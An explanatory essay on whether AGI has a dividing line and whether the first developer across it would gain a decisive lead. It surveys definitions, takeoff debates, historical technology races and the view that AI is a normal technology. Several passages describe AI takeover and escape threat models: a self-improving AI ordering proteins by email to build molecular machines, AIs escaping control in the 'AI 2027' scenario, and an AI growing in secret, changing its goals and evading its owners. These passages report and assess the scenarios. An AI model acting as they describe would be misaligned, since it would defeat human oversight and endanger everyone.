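# Is there a dividing line between AGI and narrower AI, and would crossing it first give one developer a decisive lead?

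## What "AGI", "dividing line" and "decisive lead" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Narrow AI is competent in only one domain or a few, such as a chess program or AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Several of the companies that make today's chatbots have said they intend to build AGI, and their efforts are usually described as a race.

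The word "race" assumes a finishing line and a prize for whoever reaches it first. It is far from obvious that AGI has such a line, or that the first developer to cross it would win anything a rival could not win a few months later. People who argue about this often mean different things by "AGI", "line" and "lead". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted under human direction, concludes that confusion over definitions explains some of the disagreement about AGI but by no means all of it.

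### Narrow AI, general AI and the rival definitions

The term AGI caught on around the turn of the century. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that some researchers thought their field had been reduced to single tasks, with the chess machine Deep Blue as the prime example, and wanted a name for its original ambition. METR's *AGI*, a short survey by a group that evaluates AI models, traces the term further back, to a 1997 paper on international security, where it meant machines usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. General AI has therefore been linked to national power since at least 1997.

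An AI system's generality is distinct from its level of skill. As Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a scheme that grades systems on both measures, with skill levels from "Emerging", roughly an unskilled person's standard, to "Superhuman". They did not settle how many tasks a system must handle before it stops being narrow, according to Scientific American.

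Serious definitions of AGI differ widely. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defined it by paid work in its 2018 charter, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define it by cognitive abilities, as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". They adapt psychologists' tests of human cognition in ten areas, from mathematics to long-term memory, with each area worth ten points out of a hundred. They warn that the total does not directly predict how much work a system could automate.

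François Chollet, the researcher who created the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill alone is weak evidence of a machine's ability to generalise, because a developer with enough training data can "buy" skill at any task. In its explainer *ARC-AGI Series*, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs his tests, accordingly puts AGI at the point where a system learns as efficiently as humans do.

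GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is AGI by one respectable criterion and well short of it by two others. Musser recounts that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced that year that AGI had arrived with the language models of the time, because these could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. But Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-4 a score of 27 out of 100 and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, a score of 57, with both models getting zero for storing long-term memories. GPT-4 also did not outperform people at most paid work.

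Passing a test is also different from meeting the definition behind it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, needed fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels when it ran with OpenAI's own memory-management features. ARC Prize reports this result in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* but declines to call the model AGI, because the games are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world. By then, OpenAI's president was saying that AGI was probably here.

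More evidence may not make the definitions agree. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held only under the performance-based family. It did not hold under the psychometric and learning-based families, and there was too little evidence about replaced labour to judge it under the economic one. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the particular verdicts deserve little weight. But the families do seem to measure different quantities. One developer could therefore be first to AGI by automating most office work and another by matching human learning, and both claims would be true.

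A definition of AGI can also set a threshold where no abrupt change occurs. "Most economically valuable work" presumably means more than half, and nothing significant need happen when a system's share goes from 49% to 51%. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, a system with perfect marks in nine areas and total amnesia would score 90, and the step from 99 to 100 might be the least significant of all.

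Definitions of AGI also differ in how much ability they require. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out that people vary so much in any given ability that no single "human level" exists. It reserves "full" AGI for systems at or above top expert level in essentially every cognitive task, a standard no human meets. Two people who argue over whether AGI would bring its owner great power may be picturing different systems, one as able as a competent graduate and the other as able as a whole faculty of top experts.

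### Four things a line can be

A dividing line, or threshold, is a point where a small further advance changes what AI is, how fast it improves or what it does to the world. The term covers at least four different claims.

The dividing line can be a difference in kind, where systems on the far side do something that systems on the near side cannot do at all, no matter how much they improve. AlphaFold could become ten times as accurate and still be unable to draft a contract. Agüera y Arcas thinks language was a line of this sort, because a machine that has mastered it can take on an open-ended range of requests. If he is right, many developers crossed the line years ago and are still competing for the lead. Sarma and colleagues count four major laboratories that released new models within 25 days in late 2025, each briefly claiming the top of the rankings. So a difference in kind does not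 by itself give any developer a lasting lead. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, "artificial or natural", so on her view there is no line between narrow and general intelligence for a machine to cross. She told Scientific American that different problems call for different abilities, which can interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn fast but plan badly.

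Forecasters call a jump in measured capability a discontinuity if it is far larger than you would expect from the past trend over the same time. For example, if the best score on a test has risen by ten points a year and a new model adds twenty points in a month, that is two years of ordinary progress in a month. Someone can believe in a difference in kind without expecting a discontinuity, or vice versa.

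Progress can also speed up without a jump in capability. Suppose capability, however one measures it, doubles every year until a certain date and every three months after that. Capability doesn't jump on that date, but a year later the systems are sixteen times as capable instead of twice. The cause usually proposed is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. Some people define AGI by this alone. One of the definitions that Sarma and colleagues collect is a system that can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development.

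Other definitions are based on AI's effects on the world. "Transformative AI" is AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whatever its abilities. METR lists cruder markers of the same type, such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10% a year. AI can cross such a line long after the capability exists. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability from its deployment in products, and both from the start of measurable social change. They observe that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct.

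Smooth progress can have a sudden effect, as heating water shows. A two-kilowatt heater brings a kilogram of water from 20°C to 100°C in a little under three minutes, and the temperature rises evenly all the way. The water then starts turning into steam, which can drive an engine as the liquid could not, even though the heater has not changed and the temperature has not jumped. A straight line on a chart of AI capability is therefore poor evidence that the consequences will be gradual. A change that starts suddenly can still take a long time to finish, since the water needs about another nineteen minutes to boil away.

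It is also no evidence that they will be sudden. Anyone who claims that AI has an equivalent of water's boiling point should be able to explain the mechanism, as physicists can for water. Some possible mechanisms are easy to state. For example, a machine that costs slightly more than the worker it might replace will be used in few jobs, but if its cost keeps falling at the same steady rate, at some point it will be cheaper everywhere.

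Two things can be clearly different even if the boundary between them is blurred. In a row of a thousand tiles that runs gradually from red to orange, each tile can look identical to the next, so nobody can point to the last red one. The tiles at the two ends are still different colours. Similarly, experts' failure to agree on where AGI starts does not show that AGI would be much like a chess program, only better.

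Narrower AI and AGI can differ without a dividing line between them, but a race to cross first needs such a line. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the history of the term, casts doubt on one by arguing that AGI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is not something one simply has or lacks, and that it will arrive in fits and starts. The essay compares AGI to the climate, where talk of a single tipping point misleads because there are many regional ones and scientists cannot say exactly where they lie. But tipping points in unknown places are still tipping points, so the comparison supports the idea of several hidden lines at least as well as the idea of none.

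### Leads, and what they are good for

A lead is the gap between the leading developer and the next, measured either as a time lag (the follower will reach the leader's current level in six months) or as a ratio of capability (the leader's system is twice as capable). The same six-month lag is a much larger ratio when the whole field is advancing quickly.

A first-mover advantage is a benefit that comes from being first and that later entrants cannot fully win back. Even a company a year ahead may lack one if rivals can copy its product cheaply, while a lead of a few weeks can be enough to keep customers for a decade. A decisive strategic advantage is much larger, enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chose to. For an AI company, those rivals would have to include governments and their armies. Many firms have had a first-mover advantage without coming close to a decisive one.

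Diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across firms, sectors and countries, is the step between having a capability and profiting from it. Sarma and colleagues report that when American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first installations. Software can spread faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. The delay also matters less for some uses. A system that finds holes in an enemy's computer networks can do damage long before most offices use it, which is why Sarma and colleagues want security policy to respond to capability but accept that labour policy can wait for visible economic effects.

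### The argument in four steps

With these terms in hand, it is possible to write out the reasoning behind the talk of a race:

1. There is a line between AGI and narrower AI.
2. The first developer to cross it gains on its rivals.
3. That developer can turn the gap into power over them.
4. The winner can direct the system it has built.

Conclusion: whoever reaches AGI first will be in a position to dominate everyone else.

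People seldom state all four, but they act on them. In its charter, OpenAI says it is concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a competitive race with no time for safety precautions. It promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before it does, typically when that project has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This promise makes most sense if AGI is something one project can reach before another. By 2024, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had moved away from this view, saying that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time.

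Each step can fail while the others hold. If there is no dividing line, one developer may still become dominant without crossing any threshold, because its small edge compounds year after year. If the line is real, the leader may still gain nothing lasting, because its rivals buy the same chips, hire away its staff and cross a few months later. A developer might pull far ahead and still need factories, permits and customers, and the states it hopes to intimidate have nuclear weapons. Finally, no developer would win if the first three steps went as predicted but the system pursued something its makers never wanted.

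Many versions of the argument are weak because the meaning of "line" changes between steps. A difference in kind is the easiest sense to defend at step 1, since a chess program and a general-purpose assistant are obviously unlike. Step 2 requires a jump that rivals cannot soon match, or a change of pace that benefits the leader more than the followers. Step 3 requires a change in effects on the world before the followers catch up. Showing a difference in kind does very little to establish what steps 2 and 3 require.

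The conclusion requires all four steps to hold, so a person who gives each one a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about a 24% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24). The steps are also in tension, because step 4 depends on the developer finding out what it has built, and AI that improves itself fast enough to make steps 2 and 3 likely would leave very little time for that.

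## The view that AGI is a line and the first across it wins

The four-step argument comes mainly from two groups. AI theorists supplied most of the reasoning for a line and for runaway progress beyond it, and writers on strategy later adopted that reasoning and added the military consequences. The two groups disagree about step 4, that the winner can direct the system it has built, so fewer people defend the whole argument than defend parts of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made the fullest case that one project could leave all others behind, expects the winning AI to kill everyone, including its makers.

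### A difference in kind

Ben Goertzel brought the term AGI into use among researchers with a 2005 book of papers. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) restates what he named the "core AGI hypothesis" in 2014. It holds that creating and studying AI with roughly human breadth and a strong ability to generalise is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating and studying much narrower AI. Somebody usually has to reprogram a narrow system when its task or setting changes slightly, while people adapt by themselves and apply what they learned elsewhere.

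Goertzel's claim is mostly about research. If he is right, a laboratory could improve its narrow systems for decades without getting much closer to AGI, because AGI needs a different design. He thought this was true of the language models of 2023, which he described as "closed-scope" AI, competent at the kinds of task that people have already put on the internet. In his view the models could not go far outside that scope, though it is wide enough to look like generality. He concluded that no feasible amount of incremental improvement would give them all of a person's intellectual abilities, though they might form part of a system that had them.

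Goertzel accepts that his field is far from a consensus on this, and that many newer researchers expect to reach AGI step by step from existing models. Later results somewhat support their view. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games would be hard to explain if it could only do tasks already on the internet, although those games are a fairly easy test.

The hypothesis supports step 1, that there is a line, but only in the sense of a difference in kind. It would also support step 2, that the first developer across gains on its rivals, if one team found the missing design and kept it secret. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) thought it might be fairly easy to test for human-level AGI, for example with a robot that can graduate from a university, but that measures of partial progress were still in dispute. Developers might then be able to tell when they had crossed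 the line without knowing beforehand how close they were.

### From chimpanzees to humans

Humans have been to the Moon with brains only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. If a modest change in brains made that much difference, a modest change in AI might too.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, doubts that larger brains were the main cause of human intelligence. Natural selection can enlarge an organ quickly, so if a bigger ape brain had been enough, humans would probably have appeared much sooner. He concludes that the main cause must have been better "algorithms", meaning better ways of processing information.

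Yudkowsky's evidence that these improvements kept being useful is that brains grew even though they use a lot of energy, about a fifth of the body's total in humans. If our ancestors had already been about as clever as was useful to them, a more efficient brain design would have led to a smaller brain that could do the same thinking with less energy. He infers from the growth that better design made extra brain tissue more valuable, and that there were no sharply diminishing returns on the way from ape to human. He also sees no reason why the returns should collapse just above the human level.

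The obvious difficulty is that no individual human could get to the Moon. Humans are numerous, talk to each other and write things down, so their knowledge builds up over centuries. If the ability to accumulate knowledge was a threshold, our species has already crossed it and AI cannot repeat the gain. Yudkowsky accepts that humans crossed such thresholds, but he doubts that so young a species is already 99% of the way over them, since an AI could copy a complete skill from one machine to another or run thousands of copies of its best researcher. He admits that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

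Yudkowsky returned to the comparison in a written exchange with the AI researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He wrote that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology of humans but less than 10% of the impact on their surroundings, and asked, "Where's the chimpanzees with spaceships that get 10% of the way to the Moon?" His point is that one system can be nearly as advanced in design as another and still have almost none of its effects.

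The chimpanzee argument therefore supports step 1 more usefully than Goertzel's hypothesis does, because it concerns power over the world. It supports step 2 less strongly, because chimpanzees never caught up with humans for the reason that human genes could not spread into their population, whereas AI developers can read each other's papers and hire each other's staff.

### The intelligence explosion

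I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, begins *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) by claiming that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He defines it as a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good argues that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better ones, which could do the same. The result, he writes, would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

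Good wrote in 1965 that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. So step 4 was already a condition. In this argument he also compared the machine with humanity, and did not discuss whether one developer would beat another.

Good's reasoning has a gap, since a series of improvements can go on forever without adding up to much. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first. His conclusion follows only if the improvements don't shrink too quickly.

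Yudkowsky makes this the central question and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced through fission. When k was below 1, the neutron level rose for a while and then settled, but at 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. A tiny increase in k was enough to keep the level from settling. Yudkowsky expects something similar in AI, though he does not treat the reactor as evidence for it. He expects that an AI working to improve itself will either stall without outside help or grow rapidly, and he thinks the border between these outcomes may be narrow.

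If Yudkowsky is right, a developer could cross this line, the one that matters for the race, with a system that is not AGI. He considers Good's starting point, a machine better than any human at everything, far higher than necessary. He allows that a specialised programming system with less general intelligence than a mouse might be able to improve itself significantly.

Yudkowsky's full scenario, the "hard takeoff", depends on several assumptions. The AI must be able to make large gains by doing better computer science than its makers did. It must make them on hardware it already has or can quickly obtain, without waiting for new chip factories. The gains must continue until it far outthinks people. Finally, it must turn its intelligence into physical power. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI solves protein structure prediction, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email and uses them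 to build molecular machines.

Developers have since reached only one milestone in this scenario, protein structure prediction, which AlphaFold largely solved. AlphaFold is a narrow system, and it gave its owner no such power. In 2021 Yudkowsky himself said that it had not yet had much impact on the real world. His scenario could still be right, because predicting the shapes of proteins is much easier than designing a working factory out of them. But solving structure prediction turned out to be a poor sign that the rest of the scenario was near.

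### One project ahead of the world

An intelligence explosion could advance many competitors together. Whether it would was a central issue in the online debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchange.

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to secretly use its tools to improve those same tools until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He was skeptical of the plan. Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s, had tried something similar and lost most of his funding within a few years. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community.

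Yudkowsky answered that the crucial factor is how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability to compete. Engelbart's programmers had better tools but the same brains, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code improves its ability to make further improvements. He thought such feedback explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's laboratory did not.

Yudkowsky later listed conditions under which one project would win outright. There would be few leading projects, they would keep their research secret, and their designs would differ so much that an improvement to one would be useless to another. One project would then find a basic improvement that its rivals lacked. Towards the end of the takeoff its abilities would rise so fast that a seven-day lead would become a technological gap large enough to let it shut down or restrict every competitor. Under the opposite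 conditions, AIs would trade improvements freely, laggards would catch up easily and leads would stay small, as happens among countries now. He observed that China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3% because China could import existing knowledge.

He expected the world to look more like the first picture, chiefly because he expected the returns on self-improvement to be enormous. If a trick took an AI to superintelligence in five seconds, the runner-up would be very unlikely to find it in the same five seconds, however open the field was. He also mentioned the incompatibility of AI designs, but that reason has become less convincing. By 2023, as Goertzel describes, the leading chatbots all relied on the transformer, a type of neural network that Google had pioneered. The argument for step 2 therefore depends heavily on the size of the returns, the part with the least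 direct evidence.

### Comparing the lead with the length of the takeoff

One project can win if the takeoff is short compared with the leading project's head start over its competitors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014). If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

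Bostrom looked at earlier races for strategically important technologies to estimate the leader's usual lead over the runner-up. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, just over four years later. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States followed within four months. Yuri Gagarin flew in space 23 days before Alan Shepard.

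A one-week takeoff would fit inside all three gaps, a one-year takeoff only inside the gap between the atomic bombs, and a ten-year takeoff inside none. The comparison supports step 2 but assumes a takeoff speed, so anyone who uses it still needs an argument like Yudkowsky's. The historical cases are also contests between two rival states, and the gaps might be smaller between companies that sell similar products from neighbouring offices.

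### Months, monopolies and "AI 2027"

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the strategic form of the argument the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. The doctrine predicts that AI will at some point be able to do most or all of the work of AI research. Progress would then depend mainly on how good a developer's AI already is, so the gap between the leader and the rest could only grow. The leader would use its AI to develop and operate new weapons until it could disable its opponents with little loss to itself. It would then stop every other AI programme, by threat or by force. Amadori and colleagues point out that the doctrine assumes the operators can control a superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at practically everything.

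Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version of this view in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Amadori and colleagues quote his claim that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because in those months AI could go from roughly human level to substantially superhuman. People often leave out the start of the claim, where he calls this plausible if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. He treats the explosion as likely enough to plan for, and argues mainly for steps 2 and 3. To support step 3, that the gap becomes power, he describes the superhuman hacking, billions of drones and robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile that he expects. He thinks this would overcome even nuclear deterrents. He argues that once America was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits if China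 accepted limits on the technology. That offer has value only if step 4 also holds.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a similar route from AI that improves AI to a "strategic monopoly". They say a state with one could reshape world affairs on its own terms, and suggest that it might overwhelm others as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. They support the same two steps as Aschenbrenner but describe the result as a danger because it might make a totalitarian regime unshakable. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because Cortés also had smallpox and many thousands of local allies on his side, and superior weapons alone might not have been enough.

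Companies have also used the idea to attract investors. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch, reported by TechCrunch, in which Anthropic made the testable claim that whoever trained the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

Governments might also start racing suddenly even if AI improves smoothly. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) argue that AGI research may reach a "runway", a stage at which the remaining problems are clear enough for a huge engineering project to solve within a few years. Money could not have bought an atomic bomb in 1932, because nobody yet knew what to spend it on, but by 1942 it could. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of American GDP at their peak, or roughly $80 billion a year at the size of the economy in 2020. Once states believed they were on the runway, they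 would have much more to gain by breaking an agreement to cooperate. Levin and Maas thought only a few rich states could afford such a sprint, but private spending on AI has since made that assumption out of date. They explain why a race might start, but they assume that the prize is as large as the racers think.

"AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters published in 2025, puts dates on the whole sequence. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by a member of the team, explains the reasoning. Sceptics expect a shortage of computing power to slow any takeoff. The team replies that about half of AI progress since 2020 came from using computers more efficiently, and that AI researchers could speed this up without new chips. Experiments need computing power too, so the team asked human researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants but no extra computers, and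 most said somewhat faster. The team thinks such boosts would compound into superintelligence in about a year. Open models one or two years behind the leaders would then be useless as a check on them.

The same member of the team discusses a case in which the United States is on course to reach superintelligence three months before China. If the takeoff lasts a year, this lead is too short to be decisive by Bostrom's comparison, because China will be nine months into its own takeoff when the United States finishes. But the size of the advantage depends on how fast capability is growing. A three-month lead makes the leader about 19% more capable if capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. So a lead shorter than the takeoff can still be decisive, provided that most of the change comes in the last few months and the leader can act on its advantage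 before the follower has gone through those months too.

The evidence for such a fast takeoff is thin. Surveyed researchers expect to work "somewhat faster", which is compatible with a one-year takeoff or a much slower one. On step 3, the scenario has superintelligences converting industry in about a year, whereas the United States took about three years to convert its factories for the Second World War. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* expresses scepticism about the one-year conversion. A visible lead might also provoke an attack before the leader could use it, since China might rather strike American data centres than wait three months to be defeated. The scenario does not assume step 4. In one of its two branches, the AIs escape control and humanity is doomed.

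### What was evolution selecting for?

The best objection to the chimpanzee argument comes from Christiano, whom *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents as Hanson's successor on the side of gradual change. In a long passage quoted in Richard Ngo's essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he argues that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, which depends on rather different abilities from doing science or accumulating culture. It is therefore unsurprising that some simple changes could make an ape much better at technology, since evolution had not been selecting for that.

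AI developers are always searching for cheap changes that would make a model much more useful, and they normally adopt one as soon as they find it. Christiano concludes that usefulness is much more likely to rise steadily than to jump. Before the first AGI, there would be an AI that was nearly as good and already doing nearly as much in the world.

A commenter on Ngo's essay illustrates the point with a physicist who takes up abstract algebra for relativity theory and learns it very quickly because of years of mathematical practice. A graph of the physicist's skill in algebra would show a sudden leap, but a graph of their skill in physics, which they had been working on all along, would not.

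Yudkowsky grants that capabilities should grow somewhat differently when people aim for generality directly, and that language models followed a smoother path than evolution did. But he denies that we should therefore expect smooth progress by default. Evolution selected humans for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and much the same brains later built nuclear reactors. He concludes that some designs allow a small change to bring competence in many fields at once. Such designs exist whether or not evolution selected for them, and AI developers might come across one too.

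Ngo replies that developers may be worse at finding improvements than Christiano supposes. He put only a 30% probability on the claim that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. A field can spend years looking in the wrong direction while its computers get faster, and then leap ahead when someone notices the right idea. Ngo also cites research suggesting that steady improvement can have abrupt effects. If animals copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, it passes through about ten of them before one gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through about twenty, so a small gain in accuracy doubles how long the skill survives. Another commenter objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, and that the total number of skills a species can pass on might still grow smoothly. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

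Christiano's view is more likely to be right. Yudkowsky shows that a sudden leap is possible, but thousands of people are paid to find whatever makes AI more useful, and they will probably find many of the intermediate steps first. If Ngo is right and they miss a simple change for years, its discoverer might jump ahead overnight. But a simple change is easy to copy or steal, and rivals with the same computers could make the same jump as soon as they learned of it. The discoverer could keep its lead only if the takeoff was over before rivals learned of the change.

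## The view that there is no line and no lasting lead

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject the four-step argument from the start. In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from May 2025, they deny that any threshold of capability would bring sudden effects, and they expect no country to stay far ahead in building AI models. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute a month earlier, sets out their general outlook. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to change the world as those did, over decades and through many small adjustments.

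### Why AGI would not be like the atomic bomb

Kapoor and Narayanan think AGI would differ from the atomic bomb in two ways. The Manhattan Project had an unusually clear goal, since a nuclear explosion leaves no doubt that the bomb works. In their view, no level of AI ability has special importance, so a developer could pass any given level without noticing. The bomb also had an immediate effect, helping to end the Second World War within about a month of the first test. They think the economic effects of AGI would come later, as companies built products, retrained their staff and reorganised their work.

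They conclude that if a company announced it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have no reason to act differently. A "Manhattan Project for AGI" would also be strange, because its managers could not tell when they had finished or how much more they needed to spend.

Kapoor and Narayanan's test case is o3, a model that OpenAI trained to search the web and use software tools while it reasoned, and released in April 2025. Some commentators called it AGI. They imagine a much better version of o3 that always finds the right web page and can download and run any program it needs. It would be superhuman at chess because it would download a chess engine. It might well satisfy several definitions of AGI, but they expect it would fail badly at many real jobs, and it could not learn from experience unless its makers retrained it.

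### Three kinds of definition

Kapoor and Narayanan think nobody can agree on a definition of AGI because people care about its expected effects but have to define it by the properties of a machine, which are only loosely connected to those effects.

OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is based on paid work, concerns AI's effects on the world. Kapoor and Narayanan like this about the definition, but point out that nobody can test in a laboratory for something defined by the state of the world. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. Society won't allow that, so AI cannot do the whole job, however clever it is. Under this kind of definition, people will find out only after a long period of adoption that AGI has arrived.

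Other researchers define AGI by what happens inside the machine, such as whether it really understands cause and effect or plans as people do. These qualities are very hard to observe, so researchers usually test behaviour instead. Alan Turing, for example, proposed testing whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. But developers keep building systems that pass such tests without having those inner qualities.

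Most definitions therefore rely on behaviour alone, usually scores on a set of problems. The forecasting site Metaculus, for instance, has a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Kapoor and Narayanan object, much as Chollet does, that developers can train a system for the test without making it useful.

These are good reasons to distrust AGI as a warning sign, but weaker reasons to think that nothing abrupt can happen. Lack of permission holds back the medical researcher, but it would not stop a government from using AI to break into a rival's computers.

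The essay's account of what AI agents can do is also dated. In spring 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel, and that general-purpose agents could handle only tasks where mistakes did little harm. By autumn 2026 the economist Raghuram Rajan, in Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, was describing early adopters whose bots negotiate contracts and check invoices against deliveries. But he added that most businesses are adopting AI slowly, and that his own bank still has no chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer. The gap between general ability and useful work remains, though it has narrowed in some trades.

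The vagueness of "AGI" can be useful to AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan note that these companies, having promised AGI within a few years, have enormous incentives to declare that some system qualifies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a goal so abstract and absolute can be used to justify almost any sacrifice. Both observations are fair, but companies that benefit from a claim about AGI may still be right about it.

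### Why know-how would spread

Kapoor and Narayanan argue against a lasting lead mostly on the grounds that advances in AI are hard to keep secret. Hundreds of thousands of AI specialists work for private companies rather than guarded government laboratories, so ideas spread quickly between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan think many analysts missed this because they had the atomic bomb in mind, and so were astonished in early 2025 when DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, nearly matched the best American models.

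They distinguish invention, meaning the development of new models, from the innovations that put models to use. They think a country can keep an advantage only in putting AI to use. When they wrote, China was at most six to twelve months behind in models but well behind in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training. They think American export controls on chips achieve little, because a lead of months in models hardly matters when putting AI to use takes decades.

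Their estimate of the gap has held up and, if anything, was too long. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief put the gap at two to three months. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, put it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

The argument about secrecy is weaker than the estimate. Hundreds of thousands of people work in AI, but far fewer know how a particular company trained its latest model. A rival that learns the method also needs the chips to use it. Rajan thinks China is unlikely to fall much further behind unless the United States finds a better way to keep advanced chips from it, which implies that the spread of AI depends on hardware as well as ideas.

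### Many small improvements

Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, had reached a similar view from the history of innovation. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this view with gears, which led to steam engines and then railways over a long time and through the work of many people.

For Hanson, the main question is how "lumpy" progress is, meaning whether it comes in a few large pieces or many small ones. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he gives an example in which human-level AI is on average two hundred years away. If it depended on a single discovery that could come at any time, there would be a 0.5% chance of it next year, and nobody would get any warning. If it needed thousands of small advances, it would take about two hundred years, give or take 10%, and people would see it coming.

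Hanson thinks small advances account for most progress in nearly every field. For example, the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the most-cited academic papers receive only a small share of all citations, whatever the field. He accepted that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, was a large single advance, but not an unusual one for the past seventy years of computing. He replied to the chimpanzee argument that, on his reading of the research, humans owe language and culture to several modest improvements in the brain, with no clear sign of a new design.

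If he is right, no developer is likely to pull far ahead, since it would have to make most of the small advances by itself. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he gave a probability of much less than 1% to a scenario in which one AI grows in secret, changes its goals and escapes its owners' notice. The scenario requires an advance that is very sudden, improves abilities broadly and stays secret for a long time, and he considers each of these features rare. This reasoning is now somewhat weaker, because language models have made broad improvement ordinary in AI, even if it is rare among technologies in general.

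Hanson's record as a forecaster is mixed, but *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate some fifteen years later, judges him more accurate than Yudkowsky on the points that matter most for leads. Yudkowsky was wrong to expect AI systems to have incompatible designs. A better transformer helps with speech, images and text, and engineers can average the weights of two image generators with a common origin and get a sensible blend. Yudkowsky also thought a desktop computer from 1996 might be enough to run a mind as clever as a human's, but progress since 2012 has depended on a vast growth in computing power, as Hanson's view implied.

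But Hanson predicted poorly how general ability would come about. He had high hopes for Cyc, a project whose staff typed in facts about the world by hand, and thought computer copies of scanned human brains were slightly more likely than AI to come first. In 2019 he still put human-level AI at least a century away, which now looks far too long. Cyc tested his belief that intelligence is a large collection of specific tools and pieces of knowledge, and systems that learn most of what they know in a single training process outperformed it.

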